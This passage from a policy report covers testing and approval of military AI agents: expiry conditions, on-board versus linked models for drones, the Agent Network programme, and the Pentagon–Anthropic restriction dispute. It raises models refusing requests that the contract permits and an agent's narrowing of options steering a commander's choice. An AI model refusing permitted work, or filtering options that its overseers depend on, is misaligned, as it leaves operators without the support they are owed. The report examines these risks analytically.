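Expiry conditions make approval end unless someone renews it. If testers have examined the naval agent with up to seven days of accumulated memory, their evidence could expire on the eighth day. It could also expire when someone connects a new tool that a pre-authorised change plan doesn't cover, or when the agent and its frozen copy disagree too often. A named person would then have to decide whether to retest, restrict or withdraw the agent. Nobody yet knows how much disagreement is too much, which Richard and colleagues list as a primary unresolved issue. Until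 that is settled, a limit on the age of the memory seems the easiest condition to apply, because testers can reproduce it and crews can check it.

### A larger model or a working link?

Using a general-purpose model in a drone involves a choice between capability and independence from a communications link. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the most capable models will probably need computers outside the drone, and so depend on a link that an enemy can jam. Smaller models can run on board but handle a narrower range of tasks.

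Memory is a large part of the problem. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 50 gigabytes even if each parameter is compressed to four bits, while one with 10 billion takes up 5. The Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, the small computer on the Swedish ALMA drone, has at most 8 gigabytes of memory.

GovAI estimates that it will be at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones. Even when a drone can carry such a model, the model might not yet be good enough to use. Larger general-purpose models are too slow for many drone tasks. If a model took three seconds to respond, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 60 metres in the meantime. These models have also not yet shown reliable performance in varied conditions.

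Forces will probably combine the two. The US company Scout AI demonstrated one such arrangement at a test site in California. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that a model with more than 100 billion parameters (its internal numbers) planned the mission. It assigned tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck. The arrangement worked in this one demonstration, but Scout AI expected to need at least another year of development before the system was ready for deployment.

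A system that relies on a larger model over a communications link, and switches to a smaller one when the link fails, needs at least two domains, one for operating with the link and one for operating without it. Test results for the larger model are weak evidence of how the smaller one will perform. Testers should also cut the link in the middle of a task, because the smaller model may inherit a plan that it could not have made and cannot revise sensibly.

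### What is public about Agent Network?

The US defence department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, has published its plans for Agent Network but no test results. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, released on 25 June 2026, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The contractors include Lumbra and Palantir, which also works on the Maven Smart System. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but it names no method, pass mark or domain.

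It also states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But the agents can still influence those decisions through the options they present. If 40 courses of action are possible and an agent presents three, the commander chooses among those three, and an error in the agent's search could leave out the best option without anyone noticing. Testing how agents find and select information is therefore still necessary when a human makes the final decision.

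There is more public information about how widely the department uses AI than about how well it works. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in May that a separate programme, Agent Factory, had deployed more than 60,000 agents. He also credited the Maven Smart System and a related data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during a campaign in the Middle East. He treated this as proof that AI-enabled warfare works, but he gave no error rates.

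It would take about 18 million trials to give each of the 60,000 agents the 299 needed to support a failure rate below 1 per cent. Many of the agents probably do low-risk work, such as looking up regulations, and need much less testing, but someone has to know which ones do riskier work. An unnamed defence official told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

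The Pentagon's most detailed requirements for drift and retesting may not help either, because they are in a manual that excludes generative AI. If Agent Network relies on language models, as seems likely, its programme office may have to write equivalent rules itself.

### Who sets the limits of use?

A model's developer can also limit its use by contract or through training. Such limits are at issue in a dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account Anthropic gave in a court petition. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans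 and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

The courts have disagreed, partly because they applied different laws. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority held that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

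According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treats a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) still treated the request as undecided two days later.

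A restriction affects a domain differently depending on whether it is in the contract or trained into the model. A contractual limit narrows what the force may do, much like a coalition partner's rules, without changing how the software behaves. A trained restriction does change the software's behaviour, and it may also cause the model to refuse requests that the contract allows. Testers can measure how often this happens. If an agent makes 1,000 permitted requests a day and the model refuses 0.5 per cent of them, the force should expect about five refusals a day and needs a fallback for each.

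Removing a restriction would widen the approved domain without extending the demonstrated one. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a contract allowing all lawful uses would not show whether that is true. A developer's willingness to allow a use is also no evidence that its model performs it well.

The developer's power to change the model later may be a bigger practical problem than any restriction the force knows about, because planners can work around a refusal that testers have documented but not one that first appears after an update. A force could reduce this risk by running a fixed version on its own computers. GovAI points out that leading US companies keep their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private and may not allow local use in combat zones, partly because an enemy could steal the model. Open-weight models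 avoid this problem, but the best of them are Chinese, and the US military may not want to depend on them.
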